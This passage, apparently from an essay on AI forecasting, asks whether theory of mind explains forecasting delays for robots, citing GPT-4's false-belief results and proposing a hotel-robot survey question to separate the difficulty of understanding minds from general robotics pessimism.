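The second explanation works well for explicit theory of mind. Grace and colleagues had a milestone for solving famous mathematics problems, which came decades early, but they had none for theory of mind that a machine could reach ahead of schedule. If they had asked in 2016 when a machine would match a six-year-old on a set of new false-belief stories, solving most of them, GPT-4 would have met that milestone in 2023 by Kosinski's results, though critics would have cited the see-through bag test.

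It works less well for robots that have to act, because some of their failures don't depend on anyone's definition. In the simulated house, for example, models sometimes completed a task on one attempt and failed it on another.

Comparing a hotel robot with FrontierMath isn't a fair test of whether understanding minds is hard, because the robot also needs cameras and motors and has to deal with strangers, while FrontierMath involves a program reading text. Robots are also slow at folding laundry, which doesn't require understanding anyone's beliefs. Some of the delay that Brooks expects for his dog-like robot may have nothing to do with understanding people.

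A survey could separate these causes by asking forecasters when a robot delivering towels in an unfamiliar hotel will be able to do two tasks without instructions. In the first, it has to notice that a guest is searching the wrong drawer and tell her where her key is. In the second, it has to notice water dripping from under a sink and tell reception. Both require good vision, some initiative and the ability to cope with a new building, but only the first requires working out what someone believes. Forecasters who gave 2045 for the guest and 2032 for the leak would be expecting a long delay from the difficulty of understanding minds, while those who gave 2045 for both would mainly be pessimistic about robots.
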